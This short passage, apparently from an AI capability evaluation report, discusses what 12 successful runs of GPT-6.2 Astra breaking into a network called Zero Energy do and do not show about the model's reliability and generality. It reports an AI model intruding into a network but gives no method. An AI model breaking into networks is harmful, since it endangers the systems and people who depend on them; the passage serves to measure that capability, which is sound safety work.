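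Even 12 successes in 12 runs don't prove that a model always succeeds. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would succeed in all 12 runs about once in 20 such tests. All 12 runs also used the same network, so they are much better evidence of how reliably GPT-6.2 Astra can break into Zero Energy than of how many other networks it could enter.
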